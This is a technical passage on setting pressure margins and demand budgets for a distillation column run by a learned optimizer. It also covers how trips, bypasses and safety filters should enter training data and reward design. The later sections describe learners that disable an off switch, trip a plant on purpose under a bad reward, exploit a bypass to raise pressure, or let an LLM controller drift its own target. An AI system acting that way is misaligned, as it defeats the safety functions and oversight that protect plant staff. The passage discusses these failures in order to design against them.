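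The result depends far more on s than on n. Doubling n doubles the rate, but if s is really 0.12 bar instead of 0.1, the column at 9.5 bar has about 3 demands a year instead of 0.07. Averaged data can make the estimate too low. If 5-minute averages reduce s to 0.08 bar, the formula gives one demand in about 17,000 years. The engineer should calculate s from readings taken about every second, and count crossings only a few seconds apart as one.

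The two pressure transmitters also have to agree. If the safety transmitter reads 0.05 bar high, the column at 9.5 bar trips as often as it would at 9.55 bar with an accurate transmitter, about 0.7 times a year. Most of those trips would be spurious.

### From demands to dangerous events

The hazard frequency is the number of times a year that the pressure passes 10.0 bar and the safety function does not act. It equals the demand rate multiplied by the PFD. With a PFD of 0.01, the hazard frequency at 9.5 bar is 0.00065 a year, or once in about 1,500 years. At 9.6 bar it is 0.059 a year, or once in 17 years.

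This multiplication works only while demands are rare compared with proof tests. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a more general formula for a function without spare devices:

H = λ × (1 − exp(−D × T / 2))

H is the hazard frequency, λ the number of dangerous failures of the safety function per year, D the number of demands per year, and T the number of years between proof tests. The function's average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about λ × T / 2, so with yearly tests, a PFD of 0.01 means that λ is 0.02, or one dangerous failure in 50 years.

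| Mean pressure (bar) | Demands a year | Demands × PFD | King's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.00065 | 0.00064 |
| 9.55 | 0.7 | 0.0070 | 0.0059 |
| 9.6 | 5.9 | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| 9.7 | 195 | 1.9 | 0.020 |

At 9.7 bar the multiplication gives almost two dangerous events a year, which is impossible for a function that fails once in 50 years if staff repair it after each event. Each hidden failure can then cause only one event, so the hazard frequency levels off at the failure rate λ.

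King applies the formula to a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare. The project team had expected few demands, but operators with experience of similar plants estimated about 22 a year. For the project's accident target, the ordinary multiplication gave a requirement of SIL 2, while the correct calculation gave only SIL 1. Across five groups of safety functions that King collected from specialists, the share facing more than one demand a year ranged from 1% to 10%. This range is rough, since the 10% is one function out of ten.

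King is right that the multiplication can lead a company to buy more protection than it needs, but his result needs care when applied to an optimizer. Between 9.6 and 9.7 bar, the column's hazard frequency barely changes, while the number of demands rises from about 6 a year to 195. An owner who looked only at the hazard frequency would find nothing wrong with a column that tripped every other day. The hazard frequency in this range is also about 30 times higher than at 9.5 bar.

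The second edition of IEC 61511 treats a safety function with more than one demand a year as high-demand. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) explains that IEC lets the owner rate such a function by either its PFD or its frequency of dangerous failures per hour, but gives no guidance on choosing. It also explains that a SIL 2 function in high-demand mode must keep working after any one device fails, whereas a SIL 2 function with rarer demands may rely on single devices. An optimizer that raises the demands on an existing SIL 2 function from 0.5 to 2 a year could therefore leave it short of the standard, even if no one changes the SIS.

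More frequent demands also mean more frequent testing. In Lundteigen and colleagues' worked case, another flare drum, the required PFD falls from 0.005 at 2 demands a year to 0.0005 at 20. Using roughly realistic failure rates, they calculate that the single-device function would need 3.6 proof tests a year at the lower demand rate and about 36 at the higher. They consider very frequent testing unrealistic, partly because it wears out the devices, and suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests.

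Functions with spare devices behave less simply. In *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) simulated a pair of devices, either of which could do the job alone. As demands became more frequent, the hazard rate first rose, then fell because demands revealed single failures sooner. If the plant kept running during repairs, the rate rose again at still higher demand frequencies because demands arrived while both devices were out. At intermediate demand frequencies, the standard PFD formulas overstated the risk, and the formula for dangerous failures per hour could understate it. A plant that has fitted three transmitters and expects more than one demand a year should therefore simulate its own case. Eisinger and colleagues also point out that a demand works as a test only if staff record it and check the devices afterwards.

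The threshold of one demand a year is a convention. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, calls the distinction "somewhat arbitrary". The owner's obligations change between 0.9 and 1.1 demands a year, even though the column doesn't suddenly become more dangerous.

### Disturbances that the formula misses

At 9.2 bar, Rice's formula gives one demand in about 4.5 billion years. That estimate is not credible, because cooling water pumps stop more often than that. Real pressure records combine small, roughly Gaussian variation with occasional large disturbances, such as a feed surge or a dip in the cooling water supply. These disturbances give the distribution a fat tail, meaning that large excursions are much more common than a Gaussian would predict.

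A simple way to include disturbances such as cooling dips is to count them separately. Suppose the column's cooling dips briefly twice a year, and each dip raises the pressure by 0.2 bar on average. If the rises follow an exponential distribution, in which small rises are common and large ones rarer, the chance that a dip raises the pressure by at least d bar is exp(−d / 0.2). At 9.5 bar, where the margin is 0.5 bar, that chance is about 8%. This adds 0.16 demands a year, which more than triples the estimate from ordinary variation alone.

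Because of the dips, better control can also lead to more demands in total if the setpoint is moved closer to the trip. Suppose a better controller reduces the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.08 bar. At 9.5 bar, ordinary variation then causes almost no demands. The optimizer, or the engineer who sets its limit, can move the setpoint to 9.6 bar and still be five standard deviations from the trip. Ordinary variation again causes 0.07 demands a year, so the plant has used the whole improvement to raise production. But if the cooling valve is already fully open when the dips happen, they are as large as before, and they cause 0.27 demands a year at 9.6 bar instead of 0.16 at 9.5 bar.

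Moving only halfway, to 9.55 bar, gives a combined demand rate from both causes of about 0.21 a year, slightly below the original 0.23, and keeps half the extra feed. Setting the margin at a fixed number of standard deviations is therefore a poor rule, because it accounts for only one kind of disturbance.

### Comparing the result with the risk analysis

The benchmark is the demand rate that the plant's risk analysis assumed for the safety function, because the required SIL depends on it. Under IEC's guidance on the first edition of IEC 61511, owners should review the demand rate periodically and may need to adjust the SIL if the rate is higher than they assumed. According to Yokogawa's *Regular monitoring of your SIS*, the 2016 edition requires a recognized procedure for collecting demand-rate data.

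The comparison is hard because demands are rare. If the column goes three years without a demand, an engineer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. Ruling out rates above 0.1 a year would take 30 years. This is the main argument of *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, by the functional safety consultancy exida. exida calculates that if demands are more frequent than the design assumed, the hazard rate can be nearly ten times the tolerable limit even though the safety function meets its specification. It recommends that designers never assume a demand rate lower than operating data could confirm, and gives one in ten years as an example of such a minimum. That is slightly above the 0.07 a year that Rice's formula gives for the column at 9.5 bar.

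Refineries have a second reason to count demands on the column's safety function. The third edition of the American Petroleum Institute (API)'s *Recommended Practice 754*, from August 2021, sorts safety indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 suit public reporting, and Tiers 3 and 4 are for use inside each facility. To conform, a company must develop and use Tier 3 and Tier 4 metrics, but API lets the company define them, so a refinery could conform without counting these demands.

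The 2022 metrics guide from CCPS, the process safety centre of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists demands on safety systems among its example Tier 3 indicators, along with excursions beyond safe operating limits. It counts a demand as a near miss even when the safety function works. It also includes a process upset that occurs while an interlock is bypassed, which the trip counter in the column's signal table would miss because it produces no trip. The DCS should therefore count demands from the pressure record, in addition to the SIS's count of trips, adding one whenever the reading from the control system's own transmitter rises to 10.0 bar.

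CCPS warns that near-miss reports often increase when a plant starts a reporting programme, because people report more. An automatic count avoids that problem and lets an engineer compare the year before the optimizer with the year after.

### A margin and a demand budget for the column

A demand budget is the number of demands a year that the owner will accept on one safety function, divided among the causes. The natural total is the demand rate assumed in the risk analysis. Suppose the analysis for the column assumed 0.5 demands a year. A complete loss of cooling might account for 0.1 of these, and a dangerous failure of the control system for another 0.1, which is close to the lowest rate IEC allows analysts to assume for such a failure. Both would trip the column at any permitted pressure, so 0.3 a year is left for causes that depend on where the optimizer runs.

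| Mean pressure (bar) | Ordinary variation | Cooling dips | Fixed causes | Total demands a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | under 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 9.4 | under 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 9.55 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 9.6 | 5.9 | 0.27 | 0.2 | 6.3 |

The column's budget allows it to run at up to about 9.51 bar, so 9.5 bar is barely within the budget. If the engineer can't be sure of the standard deviation to within 20%, the limit should be 9.4 bar, where even a standard deviation of 0.12 bar leaves a margin of five standard deviations. This lower limit gives up 1.2% of the feed.

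For another unit, the steps would be:

1. Take the demand rate for the safety function from the risk analysis.
2. Subtract the causes that do not depend on the operating point.
3. Measure s and n from fast data, with the optimizer running, since its own moves add variation.
4. List the larger disturbances of the past few years, with the peak that each one reached.
5. Add up the demands at several operating points and choose the highest one that fits the budget.
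6. Enforce that value as a fixed limit on the setpoint in the DCS, where the optimizer can't change it.
7. Repeat the measurements after each retraining or change to the control loops.

Step 3 needs a trial period because s isn't known until the optimizer is running. Operating at 9.3 bar for the first month has little downside and provides the data to estimate s.

The owner also has to decide in advance what happens when the column uses up its budget. If the true rate is 0.5 demands a year, the chance of two or more in one year is 9%, and the chance of three or more is 1.4%. Two demands within twelve months could therefore lower the limit to 9.4 bar until an engineer has explained both. A third could fix the pressure at 9.0 bar until the owner has revised the risk analysis. Demands during restarts, such as the one after the wind-up in the earlier example, should also count, because the safety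 function has to act in the same way.

Counting how often the pressure rises through a lower level reveals an error in the margin sooner than waiting for demands, because these crossings are much more frequent. At 9.5 bar with a standard deviation of 0.1, the pressure should rise through 9.8 bar about 16 times a month. If the standard deviation has grown to 0.12, it will do so about 64 times, so a month of data is enough to notice. The cooling dips are too rare to affect this count, so someone has to log the peak pressure of every dip, and the estimate for them will stay rough for years.

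### What happened when a target sat on a limit

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a July 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, shows what can go wrong when a plant has no margin. A large language model wrote two purity setpoints every 5 minutes for a standard simulated distillation column, and a conventional predictive controller carried them out. Before each setpoint took effect, a rule-based gate copied the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead, and checked it against nine limits. If the copy broke any of them, the gate blocked the setpoint and kept the last one it had accepted.

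The main test consisted of 250 one-hour runs, 200 with the gate and 50 without it. The gated runs were ten repetitions of each combination of four operating points and five scenarios. The gate blocked 590 setpoints, 534 of them because Rosenthal had set both the target purity and the highest permitted purity of the top product at 99%. The predictive controller tended to settle a few thousandths to a few hundredths of a percentage point above the target, which broke the limit. In 221 of the 590 cases, the gate blocked the target itself and replaced it with the same value.

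At one operating point, with 20% less feed than normal, all 50 runs stopped at the first decision. The copied column crossed the purity limit after 0.1 minutes, before the simulated disturbance began at 5 minutes, and the gate had no earlier setpoint to keep. The language model had behaved well there in runs without the gate. Elsewhere, the gate helped by replacing 318 setpoints that had moved away from the target, and at the normal operating point the column stayed at least as close to its target as it did without the gate.

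These limits were purity limits inside a simulation, so no block corresponds to an SIS trip, and Rosenthal tested only one column. The gate's model was also an exact copy of the process, which no real plant could offer. Even so, the main failure came from simple geometry and would be easy to repeat. Suppose an engineer limits the column's pressure setpoint to 9.5 bar and also has the DCS reject any move while the measured pressure is above 9.5 bar. With the setpoint at its limit, the measured pressure is above 9.5 bar about half the time, so the DCS would needlessly reject about half of the optimizer's moves. The check on the measured pressure needs its own, higher limit, such as 9.8 bar. Rosenthal proposes a similar remedy, setting the target inside the limits by at least the usual overshoot, but did not test it.

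The gate's substitute setpoint also caused trouble. At one operating point with 20% more feed than normal, a further rise in feed disturbed the column, and in 6 of 10 runs without the gate the language model began using the worsening purity as its new target. With the gate in place, the early steps were still accepted because each one looked harmless over the next 30 minutes. When the gate did block a setpoint, it substituted the last accepted one, which had already drifted. The gate reduced the median error over the hour from 6.4 to 0.49 in Rosenthal's units, but none of the runs he checked returned to the target within the hour. Adding one instruction to the language model's prompt removed the drift in all ten repetitions.

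A pressure limit can drift in the same way. If the optimizer raises the column pressure from 9.2 bar in steps of 0.1 bar and the DCS rejects 9.6, the last accepted setpoint is 9.5, the highest the DCS has allowed. The DCS can hold that setpoint for a cycle or two. If the optimizer keeps sending higher setpoints, the DCS should switch to the prepared setpoint of 9.0 bar.

The study also supports measuring s with the optimizer running. When the task was to hold the column steady against disturbances, the language model's 95th-percentile error was about ten times that of the predictive controller working alone (3.90 against 0.38). With a different language model, the error was 1.7 to 2 times the controller's. When the column had to reach its targets from an unsuitable starting point, the first model did better than the predictive controller by a factor of 2.8. Neither language model resembles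 a controller trained on plant data, so these ratios may not carry over, but an owner who calculates the margin from pressure data recorded before the optimizer was installed is assuming a ratio of one.

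## How trips and bypasses should enter training data and the objective

The 9.5 bar limit in the DCS holds regardless of what the optimizer has learned. Training still matters, because a badly trained optimizer constantly pushes against that limit and makes other wrong moves that no limit covers. Many of these faults start in the plant's historical data, where the modelling team has to decide how to treat rows recorded during trips and bypasses.

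### What deleting shutdowns removes

Shutdown rows look like bad data because steam is zero and the purity reading doesn't move, so ordinary screening for faulty values removes many of them without anyone deciding to. Linares and Spinner frequently need six months to a year of one-minute data for a model. At 9.5 bar the column has 0.43 demands a year, so a year of data has a 65% chance of containing none. If a trip does appear, it is probably the only one.

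The rows just before a trip are valuable because they record high pressures, which are rare. Ordinary variation takes the column above 9.9 bar for only about 17 minutes a year. A team that also deletes the hour before each trip, to be safe, leaves the model with almost no data in the region where its accuracy matters most.

Deleting shutdowns from the data also biases the comparison between pressures. Suppose that an extra 0.1 bar of pressure earns 300,000 euros a year and each trip costs 200,000. If the column ran for half of last year at 9.5 bar and half at 9.6, the higher pressure earned an extra 150,000 euros but caused about three trips, which cost 600,000. Once the team deletes the shutdowns, the data include the 150,000 gain but not the 600,000 loss, so 9.6 bar looks better. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), a paper about learning agents that people sometimes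 stop, warn that removing the interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a similar gap in robotics. The critic, the part of a learner that estimates how good each action is, is trained only on stored safe actions, so in use it has to evaluate actions that were probably absent from its training data.

Joining the rows on either side of a deleted period causes a smaller error. If the last row before the gap has a pressure of 9.95 bar and the next has 9.2, the model learns that pressure can fall by 0.75 bar in 5 minutes for no reason. The team should end one sequence at the gap and start another after it.

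It is better to keep every row and label it with the state from the process column's state table, such as normal, tripped, start-up or bypassed. The team can then exclude the tripped rows from the part of the model that relates steam to purity, and keep each trip as an event with a time, a peak pressure and a cost.

### Unlabelled trips, bypasses and forced values

Keeping the rows without labels causes different errors. In the wind-up example, the steam setpoint rose from 20 to 26 t/h after the trip while the purity fell, so the history contains 20 rows that pair a higher steam setpoint with lower purity. Suppose the true effect is 0.5 points of purity for each t/h, the setpoint normally varies by 0.5 t/h, and the purity was 10 points low during the trip. In a straight-line fit to a year of 5-minute data, which has 105,000 rows, those 20 rows lower the estimated effect by about 6%. Four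 such trips lower it by 22%. The rows have this much influence because the setpoint moved much further than usual.

An unlabelled bypass makes high pressure look less dangerous than it is. If the column reached 10.0 bar three times, once during a bypass, it tripped only twice. A model that estimates the chance of a trip from pressure will then estimate two in three at 10.0 bar, which cuts the apparent cost of reaching that pressure from 200,000 euros to about 133,000.

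Proof tests are worse because they can record a high pressure that never occurred. To test the high-pressure function, a technician may feed a false signal into the safety transmitter's input and raise it until the function responds, with the valve bypassed so that production continues. The history then contains a row with a pressure of 10.6 bar, steam steady at 20 t/h and no consequences. A forced reading that sits at 9.0 bar for a few hours does less harm to a model, because stale-tag screening will usually catch it.

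Most of the missing labels can be recovered from work permits, shift logs or the SIS's own event record. If someone made a bypass with engineering tools that left no record, the team can search for rows in which the control system's own transmitter reached 10.0 bar and no trip followed. Those rows need either an explanation or a label of "unknown". The team can also charge each of them the 200,000 euros that a trip would have cost, for reasons explained in the discussion of the objective.

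### The setpoint proposed and the setpoint that took effect

The DCS sometimes changes the optimizer's proposed setpoint. Suppose the optimizer proposes 9.6 bar and the DCS holds the pressure setpoint at 9.5. If the log stores only the proposal, the next model will associate 9.6 bar with 0.43 demands a year, when the real figure is 6.3. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that critics should be trained on the action the equipment carried out, because otherwise they assign outcomes to actions that were never applied.

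Storing only the effective setpoint also loses information. Engineers can't tell how often the optimizer was at its limit or how far its proposed setpoints exceeded that limit, and some training methods need the proposals themselves. Two designs for learning with a safety filter therefore store both the proposed and the effective value at every step: *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026).

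A process plant's log should include a third value, the measured flow or pressure, because after a trip the equipment no longer follows the setpoint that the DCS accepted. All three values should be stored with the state label.

### What simulators do at a trip

Simulated trips can fill the gap in the history, if the simulator keeps running long enough to show what a trip costs. The Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993, is a widely used test plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, gives its shutdown limits:

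- reactor pressure of 3,000 kPa gauge (30 bar above atmospheric)
- reactor temperature of 175 °C
- liquid volume outside 2 to 24 m³ in the reactor, 1 to 12 m³ in the separator or 1 to 8 m³ in the stripper

The simulator compares these limits with the true state of the plant, not with the measurements, and stops as soon as the plant crosses one. The protection therefore never fails or trips by mistake, and it has no bypass. An optimizer trained on the simulator would have no shutdown or restart to learn from and would never encounter a steam setpoint that has stopped working.

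Ending runs at shutdown also leaves less data on the faults that matter most. In *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026), runs last 48 hours, and most include 40 hours of fault. The runs for faults 6 and 18 ended after about 7 and 12 hours of fault because the plant crossed its shutdown limits. A model trained on the pooled rows would get less than a quarter as much data on those two faults combined as on any other two.

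Studies on the benchmark also differ in how they count a trip. Alhazmi put language models above the ordinary control loops and counted a run as a failure if it ended in a trip or an orderly shutdown. The loops alone tripped in 15 of 39 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 with high reasoning effort had no trips, and neither did a controller that experts had designed for the plant. In the runs where the loops alone had tripped, the language model used about 19% less of one reactant feed than the expert controller. Both had perfect scores on the pass-or-fail measure, so training on that measure alone would not reward a learner for recovering the lost production.

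*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) scores reinforcement-learning controllers on the same plant on a graded scale. The score starts at 1 and loses 0.5 times the share of time in violation, 0.3 times a measure of the worst outcomes and 0.2 times the recovery time as a share of the run. A score below 0.8 is a failure. This is a sensible way to grade small excursions, but the formula has no separate term for a shutdown and needs one. If a controller broke a limit only in the last 2 hours of a 48-hour run, the violation and recovery terms would together subtract about 0.03, and whether the controller passed would depend on the worst-outcome term.

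When a simulated run ends at a limit, the designer also has to set the value of what comes afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) distinguishes runs that terminate because they break a limit from runs that are truncated, without penalty, at their full length of 1,200 steps. Truncation happens only because the simulation stops. A column running well at the end of a simulated day would have kept earning reward, so a critic that assigns zero future value at that point will undervalue good operation.

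A wrong value at termination can make a trip attractive. Suppose the reward is minus the column's steam cost, 50 euros per 5-minute step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Running forever is then worth −50 / (1 − 0.99) = −5,000 euros, while a trip that ends the run is worth zero. The learner will trip the column on purpose unless the penalty for a trip is more than 5,000 euros. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) warns of this problem for motors and suggests a penalty of −1 / (1 − γ), which is the lowest possible discounted return if no step's reward is below −1.

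Some stops have no published limit, for example when an operator shuts the column down because something looks wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) treats an outside observer's decision to stop the agent as evidence of a hidden cost that builds up over time, and has the agent estimate that cost. This approach did considerably better than penalizing each stop directly. The approach suits manual shutdowns, but the high-pressure trip has a known threshold, so there is no hidden cost to estimate.

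For the column, the simulator should close the steam valve at 10.0 bar, let the column cool, and run the restart procedure before optimization resumes. It should also include spurious trips and bypasses. The reward then automatically includes the lost production, and the training set contains the states missing from the historical data.

### Why a bypass removes the trip cost

The objective has to weigh production against trips. The modelling team can use the two prices above to combine the income from pressure with the demand rates from the margin calculation. The table gives figures in thousands of euros per year, counting income from 9.2 bar upwards.

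| Mean pressure (bar) | Extra income | Demands a year | Net, function working | Net, function bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 0 | 0.24 | −47 | 0 |
| 9.4 | 600 | 0.30 | 540 | 600 |
| 9.5 | 900 | 0.43 | 814 | 900 |
| 9.53 | 990 | 0.67 | 856 | 990 |
| 9.6 | 1,200 | 6.3 | −70 | 1,200 |
| 10.1 | 2,700 | continual trips | cannot run | 2,700 |

With the function working, the best pressure is about 9.53 bar. At that point, each further 0.01 bar earns 30,000 euros a year but adds about 0.15 demands, which cost the same amount. Running 0.07 bar too high loses about 926,000 euros a year, while running 0.13 bar too low loses 316,000, so an optimizer should stay low when its margin is uncertain. Demands at the best pressure also exceed the column's budget of 0.5 a year. To stay within the risk analysis, the owner holds the limit at 9.5 bar, which costs about 42,000 euros a year in this calculation.

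During a bypass, pressure can reach 10.0 bar without a trip. The 200,000 euro trip cost drops out of the objective, and no other term penalizes higher pressure, so the best pressure is the highest that another limit allows. If no other limit exists, the optimizer will go past 10.0 bar, which mattered only because of the trip. Moving up 0.1 bar in each cycle from 9.5, it would pass the trip point in 30 minutes. The gain would be tiny. At 10.1 bar the column earns about 225 euros an hour more than at 9.5, or 450 euros over a 2-hour transmitter repair.

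In a real column, income would not keep rising in a straight line with pressure, because separation gets harder at high pressure. The column would therefore have an optimum even without a trip cost, but nothing would keep that optimum below 10.0 bar.

The objective fails here because it includes the cost of a trip but not the cost of the accident that the trip prevents. If the owner puts the expected harm of a demand without protection at 20 million euros, the best pressure during a bypass is about 9.16 bar, well below the normal one. An optimizer whose objective includes both costs will therefore lower the pressure during a bypass by itself.

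### Comparing the remedies

Including the cost of an accident in the objective is the most complete remedy in theory, but the hardest to carry out. It requires a cost estimate for injuries and damage, which no plant has the data to check. The other remedies don't need this estimate.

The smallest change is to penalize the demand instead of the trip. Whenever the control system's own transmitter reaches 10.0 bar, the reward drops by 200,000 euros whether or not the steam valve closes, so the best pressure stays at 9.53 bar during a bypass. For the same reason, the modelling team should add the penalty to old rows where the column reached 10.0 bar during a bypass. Demands are rare, so a learner that relies on real ones will wait years for each example. It can use the calculated demand rate instead of the count.

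Penalizing nearness to the limit gives the learner a signal every few minutes. Penalties for crossing limits are common, and Linares and Spinner include them in their objective. Suppose each 0.1 bar of measured pressure above 9.5 bar costs 600,000 euros a year, twice what the extra pressure earns. At a mean of 9.5 bar, the pressure is above 9.5 half the time, so a small rise in the mean adds as much penalty as income, and the optimum is 9.5 bar with or without the trip. But the optimum depends on prices. If the value of extra feed rises by half, the optimum during a bypass moves to about 9.57 bar. If it doubles, the penalty no longer limits the pressure.

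Sun and colleagues learn the size of the penalty during training. In their nuclear plant simulation, the weight on each limit changes more slowly than the controller learns, so the controller has time to adapt before the weight grows. The penalty is based on the moments when the plant's state is outside its limits, not on trips, so a bypass would not remove it. The learned weight can still be too small after prices change.

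A fixed limit in state logic does not depend on prices. The state table holds the pressure at 9.0 bar during a bypass, however large the reward for raising it. Compared with running at 9.5 bar, this costs about 188 euros an hour, or 375 euros for a 2-hour repair.

The last remedy is to keep the bypass status out of the reward and the learned policy's inputs. Suppose the function is out of service 5% of the time and the learner cannot tell when. A demand then costs it 190,000 euros on average instead of 200,000, and its best pressure rises by only about 0.001 bar. If it receives the status, it can run at 9.53 bar on normal days and as high as possible during bypasses. According to *Discovering Agents* (2022), an agent usually does worse if it ignores what it could know about how others override its decisions. For the column, the loss is small because state logic sets the pressure during a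 bypass anyway.

Withholding the bypass status is weak protection on its own. An optimizer that reads the last hour or two of data may infer a bypass from a frozen safety transmitter, or from a pressure that reached 10.0 bar without a trip. One that keeps learning in service could also learn during a month-long bypass that high pressure carries no penalty.

| Remedy | Best pressure, function working | Best pressure, function bypassed | Main weakness |
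|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per trip only | 9.53 bar | As high as any other limit allows | The cost vanishes |
| Cost per demand | 9.53 bar | 9.53 bar | Real demands are too rare to learn from |
| Cost per trip, with a penalty above 9.5 bar | 9.48 bar | 9.50 bar | Higher prices can outbid it |
| Cost per trip and per accident | 9.52 bar | 9.16 bar | Depends on a figure nobody can check |
| Fixed limits in state logic | 9.5 bar | 9.0 bar | Covers only the states on the list |

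The fixed limit is necessary because it is the only remedy an engineer can test in full. The best addition to it is a cost per demand, calculated from pressure. With that cost in the objective, the optimizer's target after a missed bypass signal is 9.53 bar, and the ordinary limit of 9.5 bar is enough to hold it.

### Safe interruptibility

Theory about learners that people interrupt seems at first to cover trips. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and takes it indoors. The robot therefore earns less outside than its designers intended, and it learns to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as though it will never be interrupted again, and they call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change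 what it finally learns to do.

In their framework, a trigger decides when to interrupt, and a replacement policy then acts in the agent's place. The trigger may be automatic, for example a sensor that detects the edge of a cliff, so the column's state logic would qualify. Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it updates its estimates. Two classic methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both store a value Q for each action in each state, and move it towards a target after every step:

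- Q-learning: target = r + γ × (the highest Q of any action in the next state)
- Sarsa: target = r + γ × (the Q of the action that the agent actually takes next)

Suppose the optimizer can raise the column pressure from 9.5 to 9.6 bar, with immediate reward r = 5 and discount factor γ = 0.9. In the next state the best action is worth 100, but half the time state logic takes over with an action worth 20, so the next action is worth 60 on average. The Q-learning target is 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95, and the Sarsa target averages 5 + 0.9 × 60 = 59. If staying at 9.5 bar is worth 80, Q-learning raises the pressure, while Sarsa stays at 9.5 bar.

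Q-learning is safely interruptible, but Sarsa is not. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by computing the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the interruption imposed. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be made safely interruptible in the same way.

The optimizer should ignore a technician's override when learning, since it should not run the column differently because maintenance happens on Tuesdays. It should usually learn from a trip, because its own pressure setpoint helped to cause the trip. In the example, the optimizer needs to learn that 9.6 bar leads to lost production half the time, but Q-learning ignores this.

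*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) demonstrates this conflict in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa like the repaired one left the switch alone and drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary search method avoided the whisky and disabled the switch. Each method got one world wrong because it either accounted for interference with its actions in both worlds or ignored it in both. A trip caused by high pressure resembles the whisky, and a maintenance override resembles the switch.

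Langlois and Everitt also point out that a team can get both right by choosing which action to log. If the log stores the action before the interference, the learner treats the interference as part of its environment and adapts to it. If the log stores the action after the interference, Q-learning ignores the interference. Suppose the learner requests 20 t/h of steam and the column trips at 10.0 bar. If the log records the action as "steam 0 t/h", the learner associates the trip with choosing zero steam and learns nothing about its request for 20 t/h. If the log records 20 t/h followed by a shutdown, the learner can learn that its request led to the trip. If the log stores both values, the team can choose which one to train on for each kind of event.

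| Event | Action to learn from | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Trip on real high pressure | The setpoints in force just before the trip, with "shut down" as the next state | 200,000 euros |
| Spurious trip | Leave the step out, and start a new sequence after the restart | None |
| Bypass or maintenance override | The effective setpoint, 9.0 bar | None, unless pressure reaches 10.0 bar |
| Operator takes the optimizer off | The operator's setpoints | None, but an engineer reviews repeated cases |

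Spurious trips need their own row because they are rare. If a transmitter fails twice in three years and the column happens to be at 9.3 bar both times, an optimizer penalized for those trips will learn to treat 9.3 bar as dangerous. The team can use the trip cause in the column's signal table to tell spurious trips from genuine ones.

The theory fits plants badly in two further ways. First, its proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so they need interruptions that do not always happen at first. The SIS is supposed to act on every demand, and at 0.43 demands a year the column will never provide enough repetitions. Second, Orseau and Armstrong left scheduled interruptions for later work, because the agent should prepare for those rather than ignore them, and most proof tests and repairs are scheduled. The column's DCS could prepare for them without any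 learning, by lowering the pressure to 9.0 bar half an hour before the work permit begins.

### Training under a safety filter

State logic that changes the optimizer's setpoints is a simple safety filter, a layer that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed an influential version, called shielding, in 2018. Designers write the safe behaviour as logical rules, and the shield enforces them while the agent learns.

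*Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes three ways to combine a filter with training. A team can train without the filter and add it only in service, which is simple but may produce a policy whose actions the filter constantly has to correct. The team can instead filter actions during training, which makes exploration safer but lets the policy rely on the filter. Or the team can train the policy on the filter's corrections, so that it learns to propose safe actions itself.

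A filter also limits what the agent can learn. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) shows that if a supervisor always blocks an action in some state, the learner may settle on a policy that is worse than the unrestricted best. The owner wants that result above 9.5 bar, but it is a problem when the restriction was temporary. If the optimizer trained for three months while the column ran with degraded voting and a limit of 9.2 bar, it has no experience between 9.2 and 9.5 bar when the repair is done.

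According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a policy trained with every action passing through a safety filter, without knowing about the filter, can in the limit perform as well as one trained with the constraints in mind. The proof assumes that the filter never lets the agent leave the safe region. The column's limit on the pressure setpoint does not meet this assumption, because a dip in the cooling water can still raise the pressure from 9.5 to 10.0 bar. The column's optimizer therefore still needs a penalty for demands in its objective.

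Whether to train on the proposed or the corrected action depends on the algorithm. A critic that estimates the value of a particular setpoint needs the corrected action, for the reason given earlier. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO need the proposed action and the probability that the policy gave it. They make that action more or less likely according to the return that followed. *FAITH* (2026), tested on humanoid robots, therefore updates the policy on the proposed action and on the returns of runs in which the filter was active. This treats the filter as part of the plant. The method adds no safety term to the task reward.

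A policy trained on proposals alone may not learn to distinguish between values beyond the limit. On the column, proposals of 9.6 and 10.4 bar both become 9.5 and earn the same return, so training does not correct the 10.4. This does no harm while the limit is in place. But if an engineer later raises the limit to 9.55 for a trial, the pressure will go straight to the new limit, even if conditions that day call for 9.3. An optimizer that adds each move to its own last proposal also has to work back down from 10.4 bar before it can lower the pressure, as the steam setpoint did after the trip.

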